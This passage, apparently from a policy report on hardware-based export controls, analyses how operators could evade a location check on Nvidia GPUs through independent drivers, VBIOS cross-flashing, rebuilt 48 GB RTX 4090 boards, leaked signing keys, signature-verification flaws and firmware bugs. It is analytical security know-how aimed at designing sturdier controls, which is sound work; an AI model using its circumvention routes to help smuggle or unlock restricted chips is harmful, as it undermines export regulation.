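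On Apple computers, Tiny Corp. has replaced the kernel driver too. Apple dropped support for Nvidia GPUs in 2018, so Tiny Corp. wrote a driver called TinyGPU for cards that users connect by cable. TechSpot reports that Apple approved the driver and that users can install it without turning off the Mac's security protections. Apple's approval does not include a promise to Nvidia that the driver will perform Nvidia's checks.

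TinyGPU still depends on Nvidia. tinygrad's *TinyGPU* requires users to install Nvidia's compiler. The driver also works only on GPUs with a GSP, according to Klotz in *Tiny Corp successfully runs an Nvidia GPU on Arm MacBook through USB4*. A small company could write a driver from scratch partly because Nvidia's firmware handles so many of the tasks the driver would otherwise have to.

### Compilers and translation layers

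ZLUDA and SCALE mostly help people move away from Nvidia's hardware. ZLUDA lets programs written for CUDA run on AMD GPUs. Its documentation says support for Nvidia GPUs is unlikely ever to be on the roadmap, because their owners can use the original CUDA. Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* reports that the project has lost its commercial funding and is once again its developer's hobby. ZLUDA might make a smuggler's customers less dependent on Nvidia chips, but it doesn't help them with Nvidia chips they already have.

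SCALE, a compiler from the London startup Spectral Compute, supports both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. TechSpot describes it as a drop-in replacement for NVCC, Nvidia's compiler. *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming*, a 2025 workshop paper on SCALE, explains that to support AMD GPUs, the developers also had to rewrite CUDA's runtime and driver interfaces. On an Nvidia GPU, SCALE can produce the instructions, but the chip still needs a driver to start it and must still run signed firmware.

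Some independent compilers also use an Nvidia tool for the last step. They produce PTX, an intermediate language, and the tool translates it into instructions for a particular chip. Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX* says that the company's programming language, Mojo, does this with a version of Nvidia's PTX compiler library. Triton, a GPU programming language from OpenAI, also generates PTX and uses an Nvidia tool to translate it.

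A compiler would be a poor place for a location check, because an operator can compile a program once, on any computer in any country, and copy the result to every GPU. An operator who replaces the compiler therefore removes little that a regulator would want to rely on.

Independent compilers could still weaken the influence Nvidia gains by tying new versions of CUDA to new drivers and firmware. Modular moved to CUDA 13 to support new hardware but added an option for older drivers. A compiler like that could let an operator keep old firmware and still run new software, at least on GPUs that the old release supports.

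### Whether an independent stack frees the GPU

The projects remove different parts of Nvidia's software, so a check could survive in whatever each one keeps. The following table assumes a recent GPU with a GSP and a check that Nvidia has put in only one place:

| Software the operator uses | Check in the CUDA libraries | Check in Nvidia's kernel module | Check in GSP firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
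| nvdriver with CUDA | Remains | Avoided | Remains |
| nouveau with NVK | Avoided | Avoided | Remains |
| tinygrad's NV runtime with Nvidia's kernel module | Avoided | Remains | Remains |
| TinyGPU on a Mac | Avoided | Avoided | Remains |
| Triton with Nvidia's driver | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Every project in the table still relies on the GSP firmware that Nvidia signed, so none removes a check from that firmware. If the firmware kept the GPU at a low speed until it received a valid location result, the same limit would apply whether the operator used a new host driver or Nvidia's own. An independent stack therefore frees the operator from Nvidia's host software but not from its firmware.

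An independent driver could avoid a check in the GSP by doing the GSP's work on the host, as Nvidia's closed driver can, if the GPU allowed it. Its developers would have to write the GSP's functions themselves, which would take far more work than calling them in the firmware.

An independent driver can keep using one firmware release for years, as nouveau did with the firmware from Nvidia's 535 series. If Nvidia added a location check to a later release, volunteers might keep improving a driver for the earlier one, and the operator would get new features without the check.

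Independent drivers also lack functions that Nvidia's driver might perform for a verifier, such as passing challenges to the GSP. Unless someone adds that function to nouveau or nvdriver, even an honest operator who uses either will appear unresponsive. A regulator might have to require Nvidia's driver, or publish the interface so that other developers could support it.

### What the operator would lose in speed

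A bypass is worth less if it slows the chips. An operator with 1,000 GPUs running at 10 percent of normal speed has the computing power of 100, but pays for the electricity and space of many more. Published measurements of the speed loss range from almost none to nearly total.

SecurityDog and Langner report the nvdriver project's own results on the V100. The project measured them on a server with eight of the cards, according to *Un développeur procède à une ingénierie inverse du pilote Nvidia*, an article on the French site Developpez. TechSpot reports a YouTuber's test of TinyGPU on an RTX 5090, and heise's *First eGPU drivers for Apple Silicon Macs* gives Tiny Corp.'s own figure. The SCALE result comes from its maker, Spectral Compute.

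| Software | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nvdriver, normal memory clock | Memory-heavy tests on a V100 | About equal to Nvidia's driver |
| nvdriver, raised memory clock | Memory bandwidth of a V100 | 1,041 GB/s, against 822 with Nvidia's driver |
| nvdriver | Generating text on a V100 | About 3.5% slower than Nvidia's driver |
| TinyGPU | Memory bandwidth used on an RTX 5090 | 33 GB/s of about 1,800, or under 2% |
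| TinyGPU, Tiny Corp.'s figure | Memory bandwidth used on most cards | Up to 80% |
| SCALE | CUDA code on Nvidia GPUs | Equal to Nvidia's compiler |

nvdriver's higher bandwidth comes from running the V100's memory at 1,107 MHz instead of 877.5, so it says little about the quality of the driver. One user reported crashes and unusable output at the higher speed, though the card was stable at the normal one. The result at the normal clock matters more here. It suggests that replacing the kernel module need not cost an operator much speed, provided that Nvidia's CUDA libraries still do their part.

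The TinyGPU results show how much performance developers can lose by replacing the libraries as well as the driver. A new driver can make a GPU run correctly long before anyone has tuned the programs to use it well. The gap between 2 percent and 80 percent is too large to be measurement error, and probably reflects which model and software version people ran.

### Training on Hopper and Blackwell

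None of these projects has shown large-scale training on Hopper or data center Blackwell GPUs. Nova has no finished interface for computing, and NVK's developers could not test on Hopper. The documentation for tinygrad's NV runtime lists only Ampere and Ada. heise found that TinyGPU worked only with tinygrad and only for language models.

Judging by its reported features, nvdriver comes closest to supporting a training cluster. Linuxiac reports that it supports PyTorch, the usual software for training AI models, and NCCL, Nvidia's library for combining results across GPUs. It also supports GPUDirect RDMA for communication between servers. These are most of the pieces a training cluster needs, but the largest system in the published results is one server with eight V100s, a chip from 2017.

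Companies that run the newest hardware use Nvidia's software. In November 2025, Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, recommended Nvidia's open driver series, r580, for the GB200 and GB300 systems, which connect 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. An operator who wanted to remove a check from that driver would have little need for an independent one. Editing Nvidia's published kernel modules, as the Tsinghua team did for its 96 gaming cards, takes much less work and keeps the CUDA libraries and their speed.

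The lack of Hopper and Blackwell support is weak protection for a location check, though. The price of the hardware is part of what holds volunteers back, and a smuggler with a data center of H100s has plenty to test on. Hartford's project also went from its first release to its second in less than three days, with AI doing part of the work. An operator with a few engineers and the same AI tools could probably build a usable kernel driver for one type of GPU, and it would only need to work in their own servers. They would still have to load Nvidia-signed firmware.

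## Video BIOS modification and cross-flashing

The host driver loads most of a recent Nvidia GPU's firmware from the server's disk each time the GPU starts. The Video BIOS (VBIOS) is stored in a memory chip on the GPU board, so it stays there whichever driver the operator installs. To change it, the operator has to write a new image to that chip, which is called flashing. Hobbyists have done this for more than twenty years, mostly to make gaming cards run faster.

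### What the image contains

A VBIOS is a series of smaller images. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* lists four on an Ampere gaming chip: a standard BIOS image, a small display driver used before the operating system loads, and two images of secure firmware. The secure firmware runs at the highest privilege level. After a reset, it loads code onto the GPU's other microcontrollers and initializes the chip before the host driver takes over. Data center GPUs need this start-up code too. The GA100, the chip in Nvidia's A100, has a VBIOS even though it has no display hardware.

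The VBIOS also holds the card's settings. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 4090 24 GB BIOS* gives these values for one of Nvidia's own cards:

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | 10DE 2684 | GPU maker and model |
| Subsystem ID | 10DE 165B | Card maker and version |
| Board power | 450 W, adjustable to 600 W | How much electricity the card may draw |
| Temperature | 83°C rated, 88°C maximum | How hot the GPU may get |
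| GPU clock | 2,235 MHz, boosting to 2,520 MHz | Speed of the GPU |
| Memory | GDDR6X from Micron, at 1,313 MHz | Type and speed of memory |

Owners who modify or replace a card's video BIOS most often want to raise its power limit. This can improve performance more than a higher clock setting, because the GPU can stay at its boost speed for longer. Others want a quieter fan or a different voltage. Newer RTX 4090s, for example, ran at up to 1.07 volts, and flashing a BIOS image from an earlier card restored the original 1.1-volt maximum.

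Card makers also replace the VBIOS after a sale. ASUS raised the power cap on one of its RTX 5080 cards to 450 watts with an official update, as HotHardware's *ASUS Astral GeForce RTX 5080 BIOS Update* reported. The chip that stores the VBIOS therefore has to remain writable, so protection must come from checks on what people write to it.

Manufacturers now set some limits with fuses on the chip instead of in the VBIOS. In the early 2000s, owners of ATI's Radeon 9500 could turn it into the more expensive 9700 by activating circuits that ATI had disabled. ATI later moved such limits into fuses. Nvidia also uses fuses to set the number of active cores, so flashing an RTX 3090's VBIOS image onto an RTX 3080 Ti cannot activate the disabled cores. A fuse could permanently mark a chip as one that must run a location check, but it can't record the chip's current location.

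### Modified images and borrowed ones

An owner who edits a VBIOS to raise its power limit produces a modified image, which a GPU that checks signatures should reject.

Cross-flashing avoids this problem. The owner installs an authentic image made for a different board with a higher power limit. The signature is still valid because the image is unchanged, and it proves who approved the image, not that the image suits the device.

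Khan reported in *Custom 1000W ASUS BIOS Flashed On GIGABYTE RTX 5090* that an image made for an ASUS card ran on a Gigabyte RTX 5090 and improved its performance by 10 percent at 900 watts. The GPU accepted the image even though it could not run the Gigabyte board's cooling properly, and one of the card's fans stopped spinning.

Owners also tried an 800-watt image from another ASUS card, the ROG Matrix. According to Wccftech, it worked on cards from Gigabyte, PNY, Palit and MSI but failed on several others, including some of ASUS's own. Club386's *You can now juice up an Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* attributed the difference to the number of fan connectors on the board, because the image seemed to need three. Club386's *This Modder gave their Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 a 200W power boost* reported that an owner later got it running on the Astral, one of the ASUS models on which it had failed. These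 results suggest that whether an image worked depended on the board's hardware, not on a rule that tied the image to one product.

### Checks in the tool and checks in the chip

An image has to pass two sets of checks. The flashing program, which runs on the host, examines the image before writing it and can reject it for a bad signature or identifiers that don't match the card. The GPU runs its own checks when it starts from the new image.

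Nvidia tried to distinguish similar cards in its Turing generation by selling two versions of each chip, physically the same but with different device IDs. It allowed card makers to overclock only the more expensive version at the factory. TechPowerUp suggested that the separate IDs could also stop buyers from flashing a faster card's image onto the cheapest model. The IDs did not prevent cross-flashing between boards with the same version of the chip. TechPowerUp reported that the magazine PC Games Hardware took an ASUS RTX 2080 Turbo with the more expensive version and flashed it with the image from Nvidia's own RTX 2080, raising the card's power limit to 307 watts. Nvidia later dropped the two-version scheme.

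In August 2023, two hobbyists independently released altered copies of Nvidia's flashing program. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) reported that owners could install modified BIOS images on cards up to the Turing generation and cross-flash cards as recent as the RTX 4090. The site inspected both programs and found only a few changes to Nvidia's code and no change in file size.

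The headline overstated the result. In the forum thread under the article, also titled *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled*, a hobbyist who built one of the tools explained that Ampere and Ada cards still accepted only signed images. The altered program could write a modified image to the board's memory, but the GPU would not run it. An anonymous commenter on OSnews likewise wrote that the hobbyists had removed the program's test of whether an image was right for the card, but that the GPU still checked the signature at start-up. The anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it agrees with the toolmaker's account.

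The GPU also seems to have rejected some authentic images. A forum member asked whether an RTX 3090 or 4090 could run the image of a Quadro, one of Nvidia's professional cards. The tool's author replied that a small group had tried something similar with Volta and engineering cards, but the GPU had rejected it. He said changing a card's chip ID was difficult for the same reason, since the GPU enforced the restriction, not the flashing program. Tom's Hardware also reports that the firmware compares its device ID at start-up with one embedded in the chip. The OSnews commenter thought the GPU model was not checked, but the tool's author is the better source. His account suggests that Nvidia ties an image to the GPU model but not to the board around it.

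| Generation | Modified image | Authentic image from another board |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, second | Worked, according to an owner | Works |
| Pascal | Disputed | Works |
| Turing | Disputed | Works, at least with the same chip version |
| Ampere and Ada | Rejected by the GPU | Works without the tool's checks |
| Blackwell | Unclear | Works on some boards |

Accounts of older cards conflict. TechPowerUp dates signature checks on the VBIOS to the second Maxwell generation, but a forum member said he had run his own image on a Titan X and that this generation was the last to allow it. Both could be right if the signature at first covered only the image's firmware and not its settings.

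The tool's author promised full access for Pascal and "half access" for Turing. According to the OSnews comment, the other hobbyist did not believe his program could install modified images yet. None of them described a Pascal or Turing card running a modified image, so an announcement on the day of release is not enough evidence that owners had defeated the signature check on these generations.

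Like the driver restrictions, the flashing program's checks failed because they ran on the owner's computer. Someone with physical access to the board can also bypass the program by using an external device to write directly to the memory chip. If a manufacturer relied on its flashing program to stop owners from removing a location check, the check would be about as secure as the cap on video encoding.

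Even a signed VBIOS protects a setting only if the host cannot change it after start-up. According to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026), hobbyists removed the half-speed limit on AI calculations from several RTX 20, 30 and 40 cards in October 2026 without flashing anything. They changed the setting in the GPU before Nvidia's driver loaded.

### RTX 4090s rebuilt with 48 GB of memory

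Chinese workshops have gone further than flashing by moving Nvidia GPUs to new boards. The standard RTX 4090 has memory chips on only one side of its board, and their 24 GB total limits the size of the AI models the card can run. The workshops remove the GPU, solder it to a custom board with room for memory chips on both sides, and sell the result as a 48 GB card.

There is solid evidence that these cards exist in quantity. Uniko's Hardware (2025) found teardown videos on the Chinese site Bilibili from January 2025 onward and traced two main board designs to two existing RTX 4090 boards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*, the board in another video looked more like an RTX 3090's. Notebookcheck reported that a customer of AutoDL, a Chinese cloud provider, found the company renting out 48 GB versions of the RTX 4090 D,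 the model Nvidia made for China. TweakTown now describes cards with doubled memory as a regular part of China's second-hand market.

The conversion is cheap for anyone with the skills. VIK-on, a Russian technician, showed the whole process on video. Tom's Hardware put the price of the board and cooler at $142 and twelve extra memory chips at $288, or $430 in total, while finished 48 GB cards sold for about $3,320 in China.

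Nobody has publicly established what firmware these cards run. Tom's Hardware says VIK-on installed "leaked, modified firmware", but HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* says the board arrived with firmware for 48 GB already on it, though both reports rest on the same technician's video. An RTX 4090 could accept a leaked image as genuine if Nvidia or a card maker had signed it, perhaps for a 48 GB test card, but the GPU should have rejected an image if somebody had modified the signed part.

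The rebuilt cards probably don't use an unmodified image from the RTX 6000 Ada, although that professional card has 48 GB and the same type of chip. Their power target is 450 watts, compared with about 300 for the RTX 6000 Ada, and AutoDL's card appeared in its logs as an RTX 4090 D.

Another possibility is that the signature does not protect memory size. Repairers have known since the Turing generation how to disable a card's faulty memory channels, which is how 20 GB RTX 3090s reached the market. TweakTown reports that modders adjust the board so that the GPU recognizes the larger memory. If the GPU reads its memory size from the board's wiring, a custom board might double the memory without changing signed code.

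Reading the image from a rebuilt card and checking its signature would settle the question. If the image is modified and the signature is invalid, Chinese workshops have defeated a check that stopped hobbyists in 2023, and a location check in the VBIOS of an Ada card would not be safe from them. If the signature is valid, the chip's check worked as designed, and the weak point is Nvidia's control over the images it signs.

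Whatever firmware they run, these cards show that the board can be replaced. The old VBIOS stays on the old board, and whoever builds the new board chooses what to put in its memory chip. The GPU's fuses and any private key on the die move with the chip. Smugglers already trade in bare chips. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) includes a buyer in the United States who stripped graphics cards and shipped the GPUs to Chinese companies. A location check therefore needs to depend on something in the chip itself, because an operator with a soldering station can replace everything else.

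### What carries over to data center GPUs

Most public cases of cross-flashing involve gaming cards. Owners of data center GPUs have less interest in overclocking, but they would have a strong reason to change the VBIOS if it contained a location check or a setting that enabled one.

Cross-flashing would be an easier way to remove a location check than modifying the video BIOS. Suppose Nvidia signed two images for the same GPU model, one with a location check for exported boards and one without it for American customers. An operator in Malaysia could install the American image on an exported board. Because the signature would be valid and the GPU model would match, the chip would accept the image and the location check would no longer run. Installing an older image for the same board, from before the check existed, could have the same effect.

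Nvidia could prevent the swap by putting the check in every image for that model. It could also mark exported chips in their fuses and have the boot code match each signed image to that mark. The device ID alone would not be enough, because exported and domestic boards could share it.

Some data center boards have an external root-of-trust chip, which should detect a modified image even if the operator wrote it directly to the memory chip. Nvidia has not explained whether the root-of-trust chip would also reject a signed image made for another board. An operator who rebuilt the board could try leaving out the external chip, which would work unless the GPU needs the chip to start.

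Attestation can also detect a borrowed image, because the image's hash would not match Nvidia's signed list for the product, even though its signature was valid. But the verifier has to identify the product from a source the operator can't change, such as the chip's factory certificate or the sales record. If the verifier chose the list using identifiers in the VBIOS itself, a cross-flashed board would match the list for the product it was imitating.

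## Flawed signature checks, leaked keys and bugs in signed firmware

Cross-flashing only lets an operator choose among images that the manufacturer signed. To remove a location check from the firmware, the operator has to get an altered image past the signature check. This can happen if the code that checks signatures accepts an image it should reject, or if the manufacturer's private key leaks. In either case, the chip starts the altered firmware as if it were genuine.

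Genuine firmware can also contain an exploitable bug. The chip then boots with every signature valid, and the attacker takes control of the firmware while it runs.

The best-documented failures of signature checks and signing keys involve CPUs, PCs and server management chips. None involves the boot code of an Nvidia data center GPU, but Nvidia could make the same kinds of mistake.

### AMD's microcode signatures

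Microcode is low-level code that determines how a CPU carries out its instructions. Manufacturers correct it with signed patches, which the CPU must reload each time it starts. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD about a flaw, later named EntrySign, that let them forge patches for its Zen CPUs.

AMD's CPUs check a hash of the public key and then a signature on a hash of the patch, so both steps depend on the hash function. According to Google's account, quoted by Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, AMD had used a function called CMAC, which is not a true hash function. CMAC produces an authentication code from a message and a secret key k. It works through the message in blocks:

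C_i = E_k(C_{i−1} ⊕ M_i)

Here M_i is the current block, C_{i−1} is the result so far, ⊕ combines the two bit by bit, and E_k encrypts the combination with the key k. Apart from a small adjustment to the last block, the final C is the code. Someone who knows k can calculate every intermediate value and reverse the encryption, so they can alter a message and compensate for the change to get the same code. A secure hash function has no key and no such shortcut.

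Every Zen CPU needed the same key to check patches, so extracting it from one CPU would have exposed the others. The researchers recognized the key from an old Zen 1 CPU as an example already published by NIST, the US standards agency. AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. Without having to break RSA, the signature method, the researchers then produced new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and a patch with the same signature as something AMD had signed. The tests of H(K) and S in the acceptance condition for secure boot therefore both succeeded for material that AMD had never approved.

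Nvidia's firmware authentication on Volta also relied on a secret key in the chip. A chip can check public-key signatures without holding a secret, so they avoid this weakness, but only if the hash function is sound.

AMD says exploiting EntrySign requires administrator privileges, which the machine's operator has. The flaw affects server and desktop CPUs from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD's main concern was that a cloud company's administrator could use it to break into customers' protected virtual machines. That also matters for GPUs, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Gu and colleagues tested their H100s in a server with CPUs from one of the affected series. But EntrySign does not let anyone forge a signature made inside the GPU, so it would not defeat a location check that relies on one.

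AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. The faulty routine was in the CPU's ROM, but a separate security processor can install a corrected one before the main cores try to load a patch. AMD sent the fix to customers in December 2024, and Google published the details and its tools in March 2025.

More than a year later, the repair was still incomplete. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a full fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. Machines without the BIOS update cannot load AMD's newer microcode, so AMD gave them a last compatible version from October 2025.

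### Supermicro's management controllers

Supermicro makes servers, including many that hold Nvidia GPUs. Its motherboards contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. Nvidia's security researchers found that Supermicro's BMCs could accept malicious firmware updates, and Supermicro published fixes in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that the firmware security company Binarly had found a way around the most important fix.

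Supermicro used strong cryptography, typically RSA signatures with 4,096-bit keys. But each firmware image includes a table of the regions the signature covers, and the BMC relied on the table in the uploaded file without checking that Supermicro had signed it. Whoever supplied the file could therefore influence what the BMC checked. Caliptra's design prevents this because the signed header contains a hash of the table of contents.

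Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes. Binarly bypassed the first, reported two new flaws in September 2025, and then bypassed the fixes for those too. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, found that the January 2026 patches worked on the two motherboards Binarly examined but left two weaknesses. Supermicro had kept the same signing keys, and on one motherboard it had put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that ran the old ones. Someone with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass the new checks.

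One of the motherboards also had a root-of-trust feature, which Supermicro advertised as protection for the BMC's firmware. The feature checked only the bootloader at start-up, so Binarly's altered operating system kernel ran even with it switched on. A regulator would need to know how much of a product's firmware its hardware root of trust covers, not only that it has one.

The attack requires administrator access to the BMC. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes an outsider who tricks the administrator into installing a malicious image, but an operator trying to evade a location check would be the administrator and could install one deliberately. The operator could then make the BMC report anything, so a verifier should not rely on it to count the GPUs in a server or confirm their serial numbers.

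### Test keys and leaked keys

On PCs and most servers, secure boot depends on a Platform Key, which controls the other keys the machine trusts. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware to computer makers, had created test keys, some labeled "DO NOT TRUST", and probably gave them to manufacturers as examples. In 2024, Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* reported that hundreds of products used these keys, a problem Binarly named PKfail.

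The private half of one test key leaked in 2023, according to Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*. Anyone who had it and controlled an affected machine's operating system could bypass secure boot. Users uploaded 10,095 firmware images to a website Binarly set up to check them, and 791, or about 8 percent, contained an untrusted key, according to *PKfail* (2024), a conference presentation.

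Computers keep the Platform Key in rewritable memory, so their owners can replace it. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recommends updating the firmware and lists a tool from Microsoft and its partners that changes the key. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices released that year.

PKfail gives an operator little, because the owner of an ordinary server can usually turn off secure boot anyway. Intel's Boot Guard is more like the protection on a GPU. It checks a computer's start-up firmware against a key hash in fuses, which the owner cannot change. Matrosov and Pagani describe three leaks of Boot Guard private keys:

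| Date | How the keys got out | Boot Guard keys | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A user uploaded Lenovo-related firmware files to GitHub | 5 | 47 from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, counting one other leaked key |
| April 2023 | A ransomware group published files stolen from MSI | 4 | 116 from MSI |
| Early 2025 | A firmware update package for Clevo devices contained them | 2 | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

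Matrosov and Pagani also searched Binarly's firmware collection for the leaked keys. Even excluding the Clevo leak, they found that manufacturers were still releasing firmware that relied on leaked keys in 2025. The manufacturers had little choice, because they could not easily change the hash in the fuses. If an Nvidia GPU firmware key leaked and the chips could not revoke it, every GPU that trusted the key would have the same problem.

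### The Nvidia leak of 2022

Nvidia has also lost signing keys, though of a different kind. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the company and published about 20 gigabytes of the terabyte it said it had taken. The files included two certificates Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, along with their private keys. One certificate was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*.

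Within days of the leak, criminals were signing malware with Nvidia's expired certificates. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows normally rejects expired certificates but has looser rules for those issued before July 29, 2015. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a malicious driver signed with one of the leaked certificates, which has since been revoked. Such certificates are of little use to an operator, who can already load any driver on their own server.

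The certificates identify the maker of a Windows driver, and a GPU does not use them to check its firmware. There is no public evidence that the hackers also got Nvidia's firmware keys. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reports that the hackers claimed to have all the details of Nvidia's Falcon microcontrollers. Such details could help someone find a mistake in the code that checks signatures, but they cannot be used to sign anything.

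Later events also suggest that the firmware keys stayed secret. In 2023, hobbyists still could not run modified VBIOS images on Ampere and Ada cards, and nouveau still has no power-management firmware of its own for Pascal. This is not proof, since a thief with the keys could have sold them privately or saved them for a valuable target.

### Bugs in firmware that Nvidia signed

A processor inside the GPU has to read messages from the host, and the operator can write those messages. If the firmware handles a malformed message badly, the operator may be able to overwrite part of the processor's memory and run their own instructions. Secure boot does not prevent this because it finishes before the message arrives. The change disappears when the GPU restarts, but the operator can automate the attack to run after each restart.

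A bug in signed start-up code can also break secure boot. Matrosov and Pagani describe a start-up module for PCs that Microsoft had signed with a key that many computers trust by default. An attacker could load the module because its signature was valid, then exploit a memory bug in it to start unsigned code. The usual remedy is to add the module's hash to a list of forbidden programs, but somebody has to keep the list current. One public version lacked the hashes for two known flaws for more than six months.

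Nvidia regularly fixes bugs in the firmware of its AI systems. The cases here involve HGX boards, which connect several data center GPUs; DGX servers, which are built around those boards; and DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. The UAE Cyber Security Council described the bugs that version 1.6.0 fixed, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* covers the debug setting. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2026) and GCVE's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) provide the B300 details. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) cover DGX Spark.

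| Firmware and product | Access needed | What an attacker could do | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBIOS, Hopper HGX | Use of the GPU as a customer | Write to an unsupported register and crash the system | 1.6.0 |
| Management controller, Hopper HGX | Administrator of the BMC | Run code and tamper with data | 1.6.0 |
| VBIOS, Hopper and Blackwell HGX and DGX | Local account | Set an unsafe level of debug access | After 1.7.1 (Hopper) and 1.2.0 (Blackwell) |
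| Microcontroller, B300 | Not stated | Change unsupported registers and tamper with data | 1.4 |
| System firmware, DGX Spark | Privileged account | Run code and tamper with data | 1.110.13 |

The severity scores in these bulletins are a poor guide to the danger for a location check, because they measure the harm an attacker could do to the machine's owner or its customers. Crashing the GPU is serious in a shared cloud but useless to an operator, who can already shut it down. The debug bug scored only 4.2 out of 10, and its listed effect is denial of service. But debug access can let someone inspect or change running firmware, which an operator trying to remove a check would want. Nvidia has not published enough detail to tell whether this bug allowed that.

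The effect of a bug also depends on which processor's firmware contains it. Gu and colleagues report that the H100's identity key is in fuses that only the SEC2 processor can read. An operator who took over the GSP might therefore be able to remove a location check that ran there, but not copy the key to another device. A similar bug in SEC2's firmware could be much worse, because the attacker might be able to use or even extract the key. None of the bugs in the table is in GSP or SEC2 firmware.

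DGX Spark also had fourteen flaws in 2025, several in a component called SROOT. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* says one of the SROOT bugs could have let an attacker run code. NVIDIA credits its own offensive security team with finding all fourteen, so at least some of its firmware gets serious internal testing.

Bugs in the host driver get more attention but matter less here. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported that Nvidia fixed 14 bugs in its drivers and vGPU software in May 2026. The worst let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges, but an operator already has those privileges on their own server.

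### Whether AI has made firmware bugs easier to find

The number of published Nvidia vulnerabilities rose from 34 in 2024 to 174 in 2025 and 418 by mid-November 2026, according to the tracking site stack.watch. AI tools became much better at analyzing software over the same period.

The figures do not show how much of the increase is due to AI. They cover all of Nvidia's products, including its many AI software packages, and stack.watch does not count firmware separately. Nvidia's list of acknowledgments provides some direct evidence of AI use. In it, Nvidia credits one 2025 vulnerability to a Tencent team and its "Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine", and thanks an AI agent from the security company Wiz. Most of the other entries name only people or companies, who may have used AI without mentioning it.

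AI has probably contributed to the increase, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on GPU firmware. Firmware is harder to study than most software because much of it is closed, and Nvidia has encrypted some of its firmware since the Turing generation. Public counts would also miss the bugs that matter most for a location check, because an operator who finds one with AI has a reason to keep it secret. Nvidia can use the same tools to find and fix bugs before a release.

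### What a manufacturer can repair after sale

Whether a manufacturer can repair a failure depends mostly on where the faulty code or key is stored:

| What failed | Repair after sale |
|---|---|
| Checking code in updatable firmware | Install corrected firmware, as Supermicro did |
| Checking code in ROM | None, unless another processor can replace the routine first, as on AMD's CPUs |
| Key in rewritable memory | Replace the key, as with PKfail |
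| Key hash in fuses | Revoke the key and use a spare, if the chip has one |
| Bug in signed firmware | Release a new version and block the old one |

ROM is a good place to start secure boot because it is part of the chip's physical circuitry and can't be rewritten. If the manufacturer could replace the code remotely, an attacker who gained control of the same mechanism could too. But this permanence also makes mistakes in ROM hard to fix. AMD could correct its ROM routine only because another processor starts earlier and can apply the correction. A mistake in the first code to run can't be corrected this way.

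Fuses are almost as inflexible. Their bits can only change from 0 to 1, so the hash of a leaked key can't be turned into the hash of a chosen new one. Spare keys like Caliptra's avoid this problem, but the chip must be instructed to set the fuse that revokes the leaked key. If an operator has the leaked key and keeps the chip from receiving updates, the chip will continue to accept that key.

Ordinary security updates work because most owners want them. An operator who uses a flaw to avoid a location check wants to keep the flaw, and can refuse the update or try to reinstall the vulnerable version. Some repairs also depend on settings that the operator controls. In August 2026, OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computers for research, warned about a hardware-level GPU flaw that a driver update alone could not fully fix. It advised administrators to check that memory error correction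 and a form of memory isolation were switched on, but an operator who wanted to exploit such a flaw could switch them off.

The verifier therefore needs proof that each chip has the repair. On servers that support AMD's newest form of confidential computing, a customer's virtual machine can confirm from a signed report that the fix for EntrySign is installed. A regulator could require GPUs to provide the same proof and treat an unrepaired chip as having failed its location check.

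### Post-quantum signatures

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate a manufacturer's RSA or ECDSA private key and sign firmware with it, as if the key had leaked. Switching to a spare key of the same type would not help for long, because the attacker could calculate that private key too once its public key appeared in a firmware image.

NIST has approved several replacements. In 2020 it approved LMS and XMSS, which depend only on the security of hash functions. In August 2024 it standardized ML-DSA, which uses different mathematics. In 2022 the US National Security Agency told suppliers of the most sensitive government systems to start converting firmware signatures immediately, ahead of most other uses. Firmware is a sensible place to start because a chip sold today may still be running the same boot ROM in ten years.

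The new methods have practical drawbacks. With LMS and XMSS, the manufacturer must never use the same one-time key twice, since a repeat can let an attacker forge a signature. It must therefore keep a reliable record of used keys, even after restoring a failed signing machine from a backup. ML-DSA does not need such a record, but its signatures are large. Those from the strongest version take 4,627 bytes, compared with 384 for a common size of RSA.

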